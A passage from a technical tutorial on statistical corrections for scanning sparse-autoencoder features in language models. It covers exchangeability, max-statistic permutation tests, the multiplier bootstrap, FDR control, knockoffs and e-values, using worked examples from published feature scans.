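The symmetry argument holds only if the shuffled labelings are as plausible as the real one. This condition, called *exchangeability*, requires that rearranging the observations leave their joint distribution unchanged if there is no effect.

Tokens from one prompt don't meet this condition because they share a topic, a style and most of their context. Brain scans taken seconds apart have the same problem. *Multivoxel Pattern Analysis for fMRI Data* explains that researchers analysing a group of people therefore treat only whole subjects as exchangeable. In a feature scan, the prompt corresponds to the subject.

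Shuffling individual tokens makes a small sample look like a large one. Suppose a scan has 40 prompts of 100 tokens each, half of them deceptive, and two tokens in the same prompt have a correlation of $\rho$ in a feature's activation. The difference between the group means then has a variance

$$1 + (100-1)\,\rho$$

times as large as it would be for 4,000 independent tokens. Token shuffling breaks up the prompts, so its maxima reflect the smaller variance. The next table shows what happens if all 16,384 features are unrelated to deception and the researcher uses the resulting one-sided threshold of about 4.52:

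| Correlation between tokens in a prompt | Independent tokens that 4,000 are worth | Expected false finds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,000 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 2,010 | 11 |
| 0.05 | 672 | 520 |
| 0.2 | 192 | 2,600 |

Even a correlation of 0.01, too small to notice in a plot, leads to 11 false positives. Reducing each prompt to one number per feature, such as the mean or maximum, and shuffling whole prompts fixes this. The scan by Fang and colleagues already keeps only one activation per feature per conversation.

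### Topics, templates and pairs

Prompts may not be exchangeable either. Suppose 120 of 150 deceptive prompts are about finance, compared with 30 of 150 honest ones, and the rest are about cooking. A feature that fires on every finance prompt and no cooking prompt has a statistic of 13. If we shuffled the labels freely, the feature would appear highly significant, although it responds only to the topic.

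Shuffling within each topic solves this, because it keeps the number of finance prompts labelled deceptive at 120. But the finance feature still has a statistic of 13 in every shuffle, so a threshold set from the maximum can't be lower than 13, and weaker real features won't reach it. Subtracting each topic's mean from every feature's activations before shuffling avoids this problem. The finance feature's statistic then drops to zero, and the threshold for the other features depends only on noise.

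Quantities such as prompt length have no natural groups to shuffle within. Winkler and colleagues compared ten methods for such cases and found that the Freedman–Lane and Smith procedures performed best. In the Freedman–Lane procedure, the researcher predicts each feature's activation from length, shuffles the prediction errors across prompts, adds the predictions back, and refits a model that contains both length and label. The test is only approximate, because estimating the effect of length makes the prediction errors slightly dependent on each other.

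When every prompt from a template has the same label, the researcher has to shuffle labels between whole templates, keeping each template's prompts together. *Permutation-based multiple testing corrections for P-values and confidence intervals* follows the same rule for trials that randomise whole clusters of people. The rule limits how small a p-value a study with few templates can reach. Ten templates, five of them deceptive, allow only 252 labelings, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.004. Six templates, three of them deceptive, allow only 20, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.05 however many prompts the researcher generates from them.

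Writing a deceptive and an honest version of each scenario is a much better design. The researcher then swaps the two labels within randomly chosen pairs, which keeps the scenario fixed. Even twenty pairs allow more than a million labelings.

### A permutation test on a real SAE scan

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, applied a max-statistic test to the roughly 32,000 features of an SAE trained on layer 20 of a small Qwen model. They gave the instruction-tuned version of this model 20 introspective prompts, such as "what fascinates you?", and 20 practical ones about recipes and car repair. They drew 100 completions per prompt and averaged each feature over the tokens of each completion. To find features for the philosophical vocabulary the model uses when it talks about itself, they compared 1,633 introspective completions that used such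 words with 1,994 practical completions.

The largest difference in average activation was 31.55. In 200 shuffles, the largest difference averaged 1.43, with 95% of the maxima between 0.60 and 3.34. None of the shuffles reached 31.55, so the corrected p-value is just under 0.005.

The shuffles moved individual completions, but each prompt had 100 completions that were presumably similar, so the null maxima were too small. Suppose the top feature has the same average on all 20 introspective prompts and never fires on the practical ones. The difference between its averages on the two sets has a standard deviation of about 0.5 when completions are shuffled and about 5 when whole prompts are shuffled. Even with whole prompts shuffled, the real difference would be six standard deviations from zero, and only one of the 138 billion ways to split 40 prompts in half would reproduce it. The result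 would almost certainly still be significant in a test that shuffled whole prompts, but comparing 31.55 with 1.43 makes it look stronger than it is.

The permutation test also leaves out one of the two contrasts that the researchers combined to rank features. That contrast, between introspective completions that used the philosophical words and 367 that didn't, is the better guide to whether a feature tracks the vocabulary rather than introspection in general. The researchers then kept the top 50 features by rank, without applying the permutation threshold to each.

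They also resampled the completions with replacement 500 times and checked how often each feature stayed in the top 50. Their 12 main features did so every time. This tests stability rather than significance, because every resample draws on the same completions, so chance patterns in them tend to recur. With independent features and no real effects, the top feature would still stay in the top 50 in about half the resamples. A rate of 100% is well above that, but the resampling again treated completions from the same prompt as independent.

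### Raw or standardised differences

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen ranked features by standardised differences but had good reason to use raw differences in the permutation test. Their standardisation divides each feature's difference by the spread of differences across the whole dictionary. With random labels, all the differences are small, so the spread is small too, and dividing by it makes the top feature look more extreme than it does with the real labels.

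Dividing each difference by that feature's own standard error avoids this problem and changes which features a scan can find. A threshold on raw differences is the same for all features, so those with large, variable activations determine the threshold that features with smaller activations must also reach. SAE activations can't be negative, so a feature's difference can't exceed its average in the first group. With a threshold of about 3.3, near the upper end of Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's null maxima, a feature that averages 3 in the philosophical completions would fail even if it fired in all of them and in none of the practical ones. Averaging over tokens makes this worse for features that fire on only a few tokens. A feature with an activation of 100 on one token of a 256-token completion, and zero on the rest, averages 0.39.

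Using raw differences still controls the FWER but reduces power. *gammaMAXT*, a paper on interactions between genetic markers, notes that the same imbalance arises whenever test statistics have different distributions. For this reason, Winkler and colleagues advise against using raw regression coefficients in brain imaging and prefer statistics such as t, whose distribution doesn't depend on the scale of measurement.

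Westfall and Young's other procedure, minP, replaces each statistic with its own p-value. *Power and Stability Properties of Resampling-Based Multiple Testing Procedures* defines a feature's adjusted p-value as the chance that the smallest p-value in a scan of pure noise is at least as small as the feature's observed p-value. This puts all features on the same scale whatever their distributions, but it needs far more shuffles, because permutation p-values come in steps of $1/N$ with $N$ shuffles. For most scans, a t-statistic with groups of equal size is a reasonable compromise.

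### The multiplier bootstrap

A bootstrap simulates the variation between samples by resampling or reweighting the prompts, so it needs no labels to shuffle. *Making Interpretable Discoveries from Unstructured Data* (Carlson, 2025) uses one to scan SAE features for economics research. It computes the contribution $X_{ij}$ of each text $i$ to the effect of interest for each feature $j$. With two randomised groups of about equal size, $X_{ij}$ is 2 if the feature fires anywhere in a text from the first group, −2 if it fires anywhere in a text from the second, and 0 if it doesn't fire. The average of $X_{ij}$ over the texts estimates the difference in firing rates between the groups.

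The *multiplier bootstrap* subtracts each feature's average $\bar X_j$, multiplies each text's whole row by one random number $\xi_i$ from a standard normal distribution, and adds up the rows:

$$S_j^{B} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\xi_i\,(X_{ij}-\bar X_j)$$

All features share the same $\xi_i$, so this is nearly equivalent to simulating from the correlation matrix. Carlson divides each sum by its standard deviation and takes the threshold from the largest absolute values in 10,000 draws. Subtracting the average removes any real effect, so the draws reflect noise even for features that respond.

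The first application reanalyses an experiment by Bursztyn and colleagues. Participants read a tweet by someone who had joined a campaign against defunding the police, then wrote why they thought the person had joined. The tweet had two versions, which differed in whether the person had read an article on the subject before or after joining. Carlson ran the 1,033 answers through Gemma-2-2b with an SAE on layer 12, and 12,005 features were active in the data.

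At an FWER of 5%, two features passed, with t-statistics of 5.02 and 4.80. One responds to articles that link defunding the police to violent crime, and the other to mentions of an article. The next largest t-statistic was 4.29. A two-sided Bonferroni correction for 12,005 tests would have set the threshold at about 4.60 and found the same two features. The bootstrap threshold must lie between 4.29 and 4.80, so the effective number of tests is at least about 2,800 but could be close to the full count.

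### Tolerating a few false finds

Carlson considers two finds too few for exploratory work and uses a looser standard, the *k-FWER*, the probability of $k$ or more false positives. With $k = 1$ it is the ordinary FWER. To control it, the bootstrap records the $k$th largest statistic in each draw instead of the largest. With $k = 5$ and a 5% limit, 11 features pass, the weakest with a t-statistic of 3.89.

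Here the bootstrap does much better than a Bonferroni-style rule. That rule tests each feature at level $5\alpha/M$, because the chance of five or more false finds is at most a fifth of their expected number. For 12,005 features this gives a two-sided threshold of 4.26, and only three of Carlson's features pass it.

Most of the improvement doesn't come from correlation. If all 12,005 tests were independent, the fifth-largest statistic would exceed 3.77 in 5% of pure-noise scans, so that threshold would also admit all 11. Correlation lowers the threshold needed to control the ordinary FWER, but it raises the threshold here because clumps make five false finds at once more likely. If the features came in identical groups of five, one false group would produce all five, and the correct threshold would be back at 4.26. The independent threshold is therefore unsafe, and a researcher needs a method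 that keeps the correlations.

Clumping also means that the list of 11 features contains fewer than 11 separate effects. Carlson's descriptions of seven of the features mention articles or reading articles. The guarantee allows four false finds, which is a large share of 11. Methods that control the false discovery rate limit the share of false finds instead of their number.

A second application shows that the choice of hypothesis matters as much as the correction. Carlson scanned 503 survey answers about the causes of inflation and tested each of 3,915 features against the hypothesis that its firing rate was zero. Of these, 818 passed. But the hypothesis was false for all 3,915 before the test began, because Carlson had already dropped the features that never fired in the data. Passing mainly shows that a feature is common. The simultaneous confidence intervals from the same bootstrap are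 more useful. For example, the interval for the firing rate of a feature for inflation or rising prices is 39% to 55%.

### Why rare features strain the bootstrap

The bootstrap's guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples, and it depends on conditions that sparse features meet poorly. Carlson requires that extreme values of $X_{ij}$ be exponentially rare, that its average square not be too close to zero, and that its average fourth power be bounded. The number of texts $n$ must also be large compared with

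$$B_n^2\,\big(\log(pn)\big)^5$$

where $p$ is the number of features and $B_n$ measures how heavy the tails are.

With 12,005 features and 1,033 texts, the logarithm is 16.3 and its fifth power is about 1.16 million, more than a thousand times the number of texts. With a million texts, the fifth power would still be nearly seven times the number of texts. For the $k$-FWER, the requirement is larger by a further factor of $k^8$, which is 390,625 for $k = 5$. The bootstrap may still work well at this size, because such conditions are often much stricter than necessary in practice, but the theorem provides no evidence that it does.

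Rare firing also conflicts with the conditions on the moments. If a feature fires in a share $q$ of texts, the average square of $X_{ij}$ is $4q$, which is close to zero for a rare feature. Dividing by the standard deviation fixes that but raises the average fourth power to about $1/q$. For a feature that fires in three of 1,033 texts, this is 344, compared with 3 for a normal variable. The bound on the standardised values also grows as features get rarer, which weakens Carlson's argument that the conditions are plausible because the data are bounded and standardised.

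In Carlson's first experiment, the resulting error probably makes the test conservative, as with the rare markers of Han and colleagues. The groups are about equal in size, so a feature that fires in three texts can't have a t-statistic above about 1.7. Its normal draws can reach 4.6, however, which makes the threshold slightly too high.

Unequal groups can push the error the other way, even for features that aren't especially rare. Suppose a scan has 270 deceptive prompts and 30 honest ones, and an unrelated feature fires with equal strength on 50 of the 300. There is a 0.3% chance that it fires on none of the 30 honest prompts. The statistic estimates each group's spread separately, so the honest group's spread is then zero and the statistic is 7.8. A normal bootstrap would set a threshold of around 4.5 and accept the feature. In a dictionary with 1,000 such features, about three would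 pass by chance.

Shuffling the labels produces the same extreme values in the shuffled scans, so the threshold rises above 7.8 and the FWER stays at 5%. Real features then have to exceed this higher threshold. Using one pooled spread for both groups reduces the lucky feature's statistic to 2.6 and solves most of the problem. Winkler and colleagues note that the pooled and separate versions are identical when the groups are the same size, so a researcher who can choose the prompts should collect the same number of each kind.

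## Controlling the share of false finds instead

A researcher who plans to steer every feature on a list can tolerate some false finds, because steering will expose many of them. For a long list, controlling the FDR works better than controlling the k-FWER, because the number of false finds it allows grows with the length of the list.

Whether to control the share of false finds or the FWER depends on how the list of finds will be used. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) scans 24,576 features of GPT-2 small for ones that predict the model's mistakes, and a person then reads each significant feature against its published description. The researchers therefore preferred Holm's method, which controls the FWER. It compares the smallest p-value with $\alpha/M$, the next with $\alpha/(M-1)$ and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. Their preference seems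 sensible, because it is easy to find a plausible description for a feature that passed by luck.

### The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure

Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published the standard FDR method in 1995. Sort the $M$ p-values from smallest to largest, call the $k$th one $p_{(k)}$, and find the largest $k$ for which

$$\frac{M\,p_{(k)}}{k} \le \alpha$$

The first $k$ features are the finds, and the left side estimates the share of them that are false. If nearly all features are noise, about $M\,p_{(k)}$ of them should have p-values of $p_{(k)}$ or less by chance, and the list contains $k$ features.

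Take ten features and a limit of 10%. The six smallest p-values are:

| Rank $k$ | p-value | Estimated false share, $10\,p_{(k)}/k$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 1.0% |
| 2 | 0.008 | 4.0% |
| 3 | 0.034 | 11.3% |
| 4 | 0.037 | 9.3% |
| 5 | 0.048 | 9.6% |
| 6 | 0.090 | 15.0% |

The other four are 0.27 or more. The fifth feature is the last one whose estimate is at or below 10%, so the first five pass, including the third, even though its own estimate is above 10%. Bonferroni correction at 10% requires a p-value of 0.01 or less, so only two features pass.

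The gain is larger in a big scan with many real effects. If 100 of 16,384 features respond strongly to the behaviour and the rest are independent noise, the one-sided threshold is about 3.20, and about 11 of the 111 finds are false. Bonferroni at the same 10% has a threshold of 4.37 and would need about 66% more prompts to match the power of the 3.20 threshold. If no feature responds, every find is false, so the FDR equals the FWER and the procedure is about as strict as Bonferroni.

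Several feature scans already use false discovery rate (FDR) control. *VFUSE* (2026) applied it to 12,288 features of protein models to find ones associated with virulence. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) looked for features that mark medical emergencies. They trained an SAE with 16,384 features on Qwen 2.5 7B and compared 144 hazardous cases with 256 benign ones. At an FDR of 5%, 3,695 features passed.

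With so many finds, the p-value cutoff was lenient, at about $0.05 \times 3{,}695/16{,}384 = 0.011$, and the list may contain around 185 false finds. Those are probably concentrated near the cutoff, so a feature at the bottom of the list has much more than a 5% chance of being false. The procedure also doesn't separate hazards from whatever accompanies them. Physicians wrote 92% of the hazardous cases but only 27% of the benign ones, and most of the rest were real patients' messages, so a feature that responds to writing style would pass too.

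Basu and colleagues then steered the model with the top 20 features. This corrected none of its 79 missed hazards and changed none of its 65 correct detections, so the steering may have been too weak to affect the answers.

### What correlation does to the guarantee

Wang and Ramdas (2020) summarise the known guarantees in *False discovery rate control with e-values*. If $M_0$ of the $M$ features are noise and their p-values are independent of each other and of the rest, the FDR is exactly $\alpha M_0/M$. The FDR is at most $\alpha M_0/M$ under *positive regression dependence*, which roughly means that a low p-value for one noise feature never makes high p-values elsewhere more likely. One-sided tests on jointly normal statistics satisfy this condition when no correlation is negative.

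A dictionary of sparse features rarely meets the condition exactly. Two features that each fire on 10% of prompts, but never together, have a correlation of −0.11. If each fires on only 1% of prompts, the correlation is −0.01. These small negative correlations probably do little harm, but the theorem doesn't cover them. Two-sided tests don't satisfy the condition in general either.

Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli gave a version in 2001 that works under any dependence. It runs the same procedure at level $\alpha/\ell_M$, where

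$$\ell_M = 1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{M}$$

For 16,384 tests $\ell_M$ is about 10.3, so a limit of 10% becomes 0.97%. The next table gives the resulting one-sided thresholds when noise features are independent and every real feature passes:

| Real features | Benjamini–Hochberg, 10% | Benjamini–Yekutieli, 10% | Bonferroni, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.37 | 4.86 | 4.37 |
| 10 | 3.82 | 4.38 | 4.37 |
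| 100 | 3.20 | 3.85 | 4.37 |
| 1,000 | 2.47 | 3.24 | 4.37 |

The Benjamini–Yekutieli version is more lenient than Bonferroni only if it yields at least 11 finds. Bonferroni also controls the FDR under any dependence, because the FDR is never higher than the FWER. So for a scan that will probably find only a few features, Bonferroni or Holm is the better choice.

The choice of correction sometimes makes little difference. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026), a study of neural representations, tested candidate groups of linked elements with all three corrections. The resulting sets differed by at most 7.3%, and the researchers chose Bonferroni because it was the strictest. Results can be this similar when most p-values lie far from every cutoff.

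### Large swings around the average

Even when the FDR is correct, it is an average over many possible scans, and a researcher has only one. In the example with 100 real features and independent noise, the false share of the list usually falls between about 4% and 16%. Now suppose the noise features come in groups of 50 identical copies, so that a whole group passes or fails together. The FDR is still 9.9%, but the individual scans look very different:

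| False groups on the list | Share of scans | False share of the list |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74% | 0% |
| 1 | 20% | 33% |
| 2 | 5% | 50% |
| 3 or more | 1% | 60% or more |

No scan has a false share near 10%. Groups of 50 copies are much larger than any measured in a dictionary so far, but an influence common to all features, such as conversation length, can cause similar swings.

Statisticians encountered this problem in gene-expression studies, which compare the activity of thousands of genes between groups of patients. In *Correlation and Large-Scale Simultaneous Significance Testing*, Efron (2007) showed that correlation can make the histogram of noise statistics in a single study much wider or narrower than the standard normal curve.

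A shared influence shows how. Suppose conversation length accounts for 30% of the variance of every noise statistic, and that half the features fire more in long conversations and half fire less. Let $W$ be the chance difference in length between deceptive and honest prompts, in standard deviations. Within one scan $W$ is a fixed number, and it pushes half the statistics up and half down. The variance of the histogram is then

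$$0.7 + 0.3\,W^2$$

Over many scans this averages 1, as it should. But the standard deviation is 0.84 if the lengths happen to match and 1.17 if $W$ is 1.5.

Efron's remedy, the *empirical null*, assumes that most tests are noise, fits a normal curve to the centre of the histogram, and measures each statistic against that curve. *Size, power and false discovery rates* (Efron, 2007) applies this to a study of HIV. The fitted curve had a mean of −0.11 and a standard deviation of 0.75, which correlation between genes could easily explain. A statistic of 3.0 is 4.1 standard deviations above that mean. With the empirical null, 151 genes had an estimated probability of being noise below 20%, but only 20 of them did with the standard normal curve.

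Correlations between genes can be considerable. Efron's *Microarrays, Empirical Bayes and the Two-Groups Model* (2008) estimated that the correlations in a breast cancer dataset had a standard deviation of 0.153, about what ten separate groups of genes with a correlation of 0.5 within each group would produce. Most measured correlations between SAE features look weaker, so a distorted histogram in a feature scan would more likely come from a shared influence.

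Shuffling the labels doesn't reveal the distortion, because each shuffle has its own value of $W$, and over many shuffles the wide and narrow histograms average out to the standard normal curve. The max-statistic test still has the right error rate across scans, but a researcher has to plot the actual statistics to see whether a particular scan is unusual.

The empirical null can be wrong in the tail, where a feature scan looks for its finds. *Solving the Empirical Bayes Normal Means Problem with Correlated Noise* (2018) shows that correlation mostly adds moderately large statistics, and that the tails of its example were much shorter than those of a fitted normal curve. The same is true of the conversation-length example. With $W$ at 1.5, a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1.17 predicts about one noise feature above 4.5 among 16,384. The true expected number is 0.05, slightly less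 than under the standard normal curve. Rescaling every statistic would therefore discard real features unnecessarily.

Real effects also widen the histogram. The simulation study *Sources of variation in false discovery rate estimation include sample size, correlation* found that Efron's measure of width rose sharply with the number of genes that truly differed. In a scan like that of Basu and colleagues, where 23% of features passed, the fitted curve would probably absorb some of the signal. *Conformalized Multiple Testing under Unknown Null Distribution with Symmetric Errors* (2025) also warns against computing p-values from an estimated null and then running Benjamini–Hochberg on them. For feature scans, a wide or narrow histogram is perhaps most useful as a sign that the prompts need better matching.

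### Why the procedure needs no effective count

Benjamini–Hochberg relies only on the expected number of false finds, $Mp$, which clumping leaves unchanged. So there is nothing for $M_{\text{eff}}$ to correct.

Replacing $M$ with $M_{\text{eff}}$ is the same as running the procedure at level $\alpha M/M_{\text{eff}}$. The dictionary has four copies of each of 4,096 distinct features. If 25 of these distinct features are real, using $M_{\text{eff}} = 4{,}096$ with a limit of 10% gives an actual FDR of 40%. The substitution divides the estimated number of false finds by four, but the list of finds still includes every copy. Merging the copies before the test would be valid because it reduces both the estimate and the length of the list.

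Under positive dependence, the FDR is still at most $\alpha M_0/M_{\text{eff}}$. If $M_{\text{eff}}$ is 14,900 out of 16,384, the bound is 11% instead of 10%, so both the error and the gain are small. Under other kinds of dependence, this bound is not guaranteed.

Leaving out features that fire too rarely is different, because it removes tests. A researcher can decide in advance, without looking at the labels, to test only features that fire on at least 14 of 300 prompts. In the earlier example, this rule left at most 878 features. If all 100 real features were among them, the one-sided threshold would fall from 3.20 to 2.24.

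### Knockoffs

The *knockoff* method uses a decoy for each feature instead of p-values. Its *model-X* version is designed to test whether a feature carries information about the label beyond what the other features provide. This test is stricter than the ordinary scan, where a feature can pass because it fires together with a relevant one.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied it to an SAE with 32,768 features on layer 3 of Pythia-70M, a very small language model. The data were 4,096 sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative. The steps were:

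1. Keep the 512 features with the highest average activation.
2. Generate a knockoff for each from the features' means and correlations, without using the labels.
3. Fit one logistic regression that predicts the label from all 512 features and all 512 knockoffs, with a penalty that pushes weak coefficients to zero.
4. Give each feature the score $W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$, where $\beta_j$ is its coefficient and $\tilde\beta_j$ is its knockoff's.
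5. Find the smallest threshold $t$ that satisfies the inequality below, and select every feature that scores at least $t$.

$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le q$$

A useless feature is as likely to do worse than its knockoff as better, so its score is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of features scoring below $-t$ therefore estimates the number of useless ones scoring above $t$. With $q$ at 10%, Enkhbayar's threshold was 0.158 and 129 features passed, so at most 11 scored −0.158 or lower.

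The guarantee requires that swapping any feature with its knockoff leave the joint distribution of the data unchanged. Enkhbayar drew the knockoffs from a Gaussian distribution, which matches the means and correlations of SAE activations but not the shape of their distribution. One selected feature is active on only 5.2% of inputs and exactly zero on the rest, whereas a Gaussian knockoff is almost never exactly zero and can be negative, so swapping the two would change the joint distribution.

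Enkhbayar states this assumption correctly in the abstract, but wrongly claims in the list of contributions that FDR control holds "regardless of the underlying distribution" and without assuming normality. Model-X knockoffs make no assumption about how the label depends on the features, but they require the features' distribution to be known. *Panning for Gold* (2016), which introduced the method, examines a misspecified feature distribution in simulations, separately from its proof.

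The 129 selections may still be mostly right. With thousands of sentences, the coefficients of common features depend largely on means and correlations, which the Gaussian knockoffs reproduce. Rare features are a greater concern. One could test the procedure by keeping the real activations, generating artificial labels from a known set of features, and counting the false selections.

Enkhbayar preselected features because estimating the correlations reliably required fewer features than sentences. The preselection doesn't use the labels, so it doesn't bias the comparison. But it removes 98% of the dictionary, including most features that fire rarely, and a feature for deception could well be one of those. It also changes what a selection means, since a feature may be selected only as a stand-in for a better one that was removed.

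Enkhbayar concludes that 75% of the 512 features are noise or spurious, but their failure to pass doesn't show this. If two features are near-copies, neither adds much to the other, and both may fail even though both track sentiment. The method of generating knockoffs makes this worse, because one pair of near-copies can make every knockoff almost identical to its original. The reported fivefold gap in scores between selected and rejected features is also weak evidence, since the selection itself creates a gap. Knockoffs are random, and all the results come from one seed.

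### E-values and stopping at any sample size

Causal tests such as ablation are slow, so a researcher may want to check results as they arrive and stop when the answer is clear. Ordinary p-values aren't valid when used this way. If a researcher collects data on a useless feature in five equal batches, tests all the data so far at the 5% level after each batch, and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false find is about 14%.

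An *e-value* is a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 if there is no effect, so in that case a value of 20 or more occurs at most 5% of the time. An *e-process* is a running e-value that keeps this property whenever the researcher stops, even if the decision to stop depends on the results so far.

Wang and Ramdas describe an e-value that could suit paired comparisons. Let $X$ be the drop in a model's score on one prompt when a researcher ablates a feature, and suppose that $X$ is symmetric around zero if the feature is useless. Then $\exp(\lambda X - \lambda^2X^2/2)$ is an e-value for any fixed $\lambda$, and its product over independent prompts is an e-process. With $\lambda = 1$, a drop of 1 multiplies the evidence by 1.65, and a rise of 1 multiplies it by 0.22.

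For many features, the *e-BH procedure* sorts the e-values from largest to smallest and finds the largest $k$ for which

$$e_{[k]} \ge \frac{M}{\alpha k}$$

The proof bounds how much each false find adds to the false share. In a list of $R$ finds, that amount is $1/R$. Each find has an e-value of at least $M/(\alpha R)$, so $1/R$ is at most $\alpha/M$ times that e-value. The e-value of each of the $M_0$ noise features has an expected value of at most 1, so the expected false share is at most $\alpha M_0/M$. Expected values add regardless of correlation, so the bound holds without positive dependence or the factor of 10.3.

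*Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* (Khera, 2026) uses e-BH to test whether a model needs a feature for a task. Khera builds an e-process for each candidate feature from paired ablations. On a synthetic task with known answers, the procedure made no false finds in ten runs at an FDR limit of 5%, and it recovered features in proportion to the size of their effects.

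Khera then tested 89 candidate features in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, in which the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Six passed, and five have published interpretations that fit the task. Each of the six needed an e-value of at least $89/(0.05 \times 6) \approx 297$ to pass under the e-BH rule.

Model-X knockoffs with a Gaussian fit found none on the same data, but the Gaussian fit may not be at fault. With the threshold rule Enkhbayar used and a limit of 5%, knockoffs must select either at least 20 features or none, because $1/R$, where $R$ is the number selected, has to be 0.05 or less. If only six or ten candidates had detectable effects, the method would return an empty list even with perfect knockoffs.

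The 5% limit applies to the 89 candidates, so it matters how a researcher chooses them. Choosing them on separate prompts requires no correction. If the researcher instead picked the 89 from 24,576 features using the same e-values that test them, Wang and Ramdas's correction would multiply $\alpha$ by 89/24,576. Six finds would then each need an e-value of at least 81,920.

E-values also reduce power. *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) notes that e-BH's actual FDR is often much lower than its target, which is consistent with Khera's ten runs without a false find. For a normal statistic $z$, a likelihood-ratio e-value can't exceed $e^{z^2/2}$, even if the researcher guesses the effect size perfectly. A single find among 16,384 features at 5% requires an e-value of 327,680, and therefore a one-sided statistic of at least 5.04, compared with 4.52 for Bonferroni. So e-BH seems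 better suited to a few dozen candidates than to the first scan of a dictionary.

The researcher may also run more prompts for the features that look promising. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) explains that e-BH still controls the FDR when earlier results determine which test gets the next observation. However, each e-process must remain valid given everything the researcher has seen, including the results for other features.

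The researcher also cannot apply e-BH to the highest e-value each feature has ever reached without a correction. *Carefree multiple testing with e-processes* (Tavyrikov, Goeman and de Heide, 2025) gives an example with two hypotheses. At a limit of 5%, e-BH needs one e-value of 40 or two of 20. Suppose the values are 30 and 10 at one look, and 10 and 30 at the next. Neither look gives a find, but using both peaks of 30 would give two. In a simulated example with correlated tests, using the peaks raised the FDR to about 1.08 times the limit. A valid correction replaces each peak $E$ with a smaller number, such as $\sqrt{E} - 1$. This reduces a peak of 1,780, enough for a single find among 89 candidates, to 41.

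## What a correctly thresholded scan can still get wrong

All of these corrections limit chance findings. A feature can also pass because it tracks something other than what the researcher has in mind, and no threshold prevents that. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi applied Holm's correction properly, but their first explanation still didn't hold up.

One study gave GPT-2 small 300 prompts from the indirect object identification task, which Khera also used. The model got 239 right and 61 wrong. For each of 24,576 features, the study compared the average activation on failed and successful prompts, and 146 features passed the threshold. The strongest, whose published description is "cryptographic keys", was active on 42 of the 61 failed prompts and only 3 of the 239 successful ones.

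Each prompt described someone giving one of eight objects to someone else. In 45 prompts the object was "the keys", and GPT-2 failed on 42 of them, but on only 19 of the other 255. The feature was responding to the word "keys", which was correlated with failure for an unknown reason.

The correction worked correctly here. The scan tests whether a feature's average activation differs between failed and successful prompts, and this feature's clearly does, with a t-statistic of 11.4. A stricter threshold would also have kept it. Comparing only prompts with the same object, similar to the shuffles within topics described earlier, would have removed most of the difference.

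Moghadasi and Ghaderi then set the feature to zero on the 45 keys prompts. If the feature had caused the failures, accuracy should have recovered, but it fell from 6.7% to 4.4%, or from three correct answers to two. This rules out the simplest causal explanation but leaves others possible. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of chatbot personas, points out that ablating one feature can understate its role when other features carry the same information. That seems likely here, because the next nine features had effect sizes of 2.66 to 2.90 standard deviations, against 2.93 for the top one. The damage could also happen in an earlier layer.

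The near-tie also explains why the "cryptographic keys" feature came first in only one run when they repeated the scan with five random seeds, each of which generated new prompts. The winners of the other four runs had all been in the original top five. The behaviour itself was stable, with GPT-2 failing on 75% to 93% of the keys prompts in every run.

Without the keys prompts, only five features passed. Some of the other 141 may have failed because the second scan was much weaker, not because they merely tracked the word. The second scan had 19 failures instead of 61, and with the scans' conservative t-test, the threshold for the top feature rises from about 5.3 to 6.9.

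Scans for more worrying behaviour have the same problem. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared prompts that look like tests with prompts that look like real use, and most of the features with large differences represented formatting. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) took features that predict wrong answers to multiple-choice questions and screened them for links to the dataset, the prompt format or the answer letter. Of the features selected by one published method, 95.5% failed the screen.

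### Why association doesn't determine an effect

Even without a confound like "keys", a scan measures how activations vary together with a behaviour. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that this generally doesn't determine the effect of changing the activations directly, by steering or ablation.

In one of their examples, two features always have the same activation, and the model's output depends only on the second. A regression of the output on the first feature has a slope of 1, so it predicts that raising this feature by one unit will raise the output by one unit, but the real effect is zero. More prompts of the same kind won't reveal the mistake, because the two activations will still be equal on every prompt.

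The general proof uses the same gap. Any model can be modified by adding a term that is zero on every activation the prompts produce but has a nonzero slope in some direction in which those activations never vary. The original and modified models give identical data on these prompts, so every correlation, rank test and regression gives the same result. But they respond differently to steering in that direction, and changing the slope can give the steering effect any size and either sign.

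Steering usually moves activations outside the directions in which they vary across the observed prompts. Guo and colleagues grouped their test prompts by task, answer and length, with at most 11 per group, and typically more than 99.9% of a steering edit's length lay outside the directions in which a group's activations varied. Such small groups exaggerate the problem, but even 300 prompts span at most 299 dimensions, and GPT-2 small has 768.

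A researcher with access to the weights can get the missing information from the gradient, which measures how the output responds to a small change in each activation. If $\Delta$ is the change that an intervention makes to the activations $H$ and $F$ is the output, the predicted effect is

$$\alpha = E\big[\Delta^{\top}\,\nabla F(H)\big]$$

averaged over prompts. This takes one backward pass per prompt. Guo and colleagues compared it with predictions from a linear probe, a regression of the output on one feature's score, for GPT-2, two Gemma models and a Llama model. When they ablated single features, the gradient predicted the direction of the effect in 91% to 97% of cases, and the probe did so in 17% to 35%.

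The probe does worse than a coin toss mostly because it reads only the last token position. It predicts no change for any feature that is inactive there, and a prediction of zero counts as a miss. The paper's counts allow a fairer comparison, limited to features for which the probe and the gradient both predicted an effect of some size. The two agreed on the direction of the effect for between 54% (GPT-2) and 85% (Llama) of these features. So the probe has some information about direction, but much less than it would need to match the gradient's headline figures. Even where the two agreed, the probe typically predicted an effect 7.5 to 11 times as large as the gradient did.

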